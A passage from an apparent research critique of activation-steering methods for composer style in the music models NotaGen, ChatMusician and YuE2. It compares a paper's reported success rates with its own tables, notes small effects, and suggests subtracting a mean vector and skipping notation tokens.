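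A classifier trained on the works of the 11 composers scored the results. With a Chopin prompt and the Bach vector, the probability of Bach rose from 14.9% to 22.5% in NotaGen and from 23.0% to 53.4% in ChatMusician. The paper reports that the target composer's probability rose for 97.5% of prompt and target combinations in NotaGen and 84.3% in ChatMusician, but its full tables show increases for only 106 of 121 (88%) in NotaGen and 92 of 121 (76%) in ChatMusician.

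Many of the effects were also small. The probability of Haydn never exceeded 4% in either model, even with a Haydn prompt and the Haydn vector. With a Debussy prompt, the Bach vector lowered ChatMusician's probability of Bach from 63.8% to 48.6%. A fixed direction can shift composer style in symbolic music, but it can't reliably produce any chosen composer's style.

One possible reason is that the method does not subtract a neutral mean, as CAA does. Each composer's vector can be written as

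s = m + d,

where m is the average over all composers and d is what distinguishes this one. Adding s also adds m, which is the same for everyone and may use up much of the push. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether, say, the Mozart vector also raises the probability of Bach, so some of the increases could come from m. Using d alone would test this. They also had no listening test.

Skipping format tokens could also help in YuE2. Yu, Ma and Xia added the CAA vector at every step of the score, including the steps that write bar lines and other notation. If skipping those steps let CAA finish more songs, CAA might match the circuit without KL weighting or a search for components.
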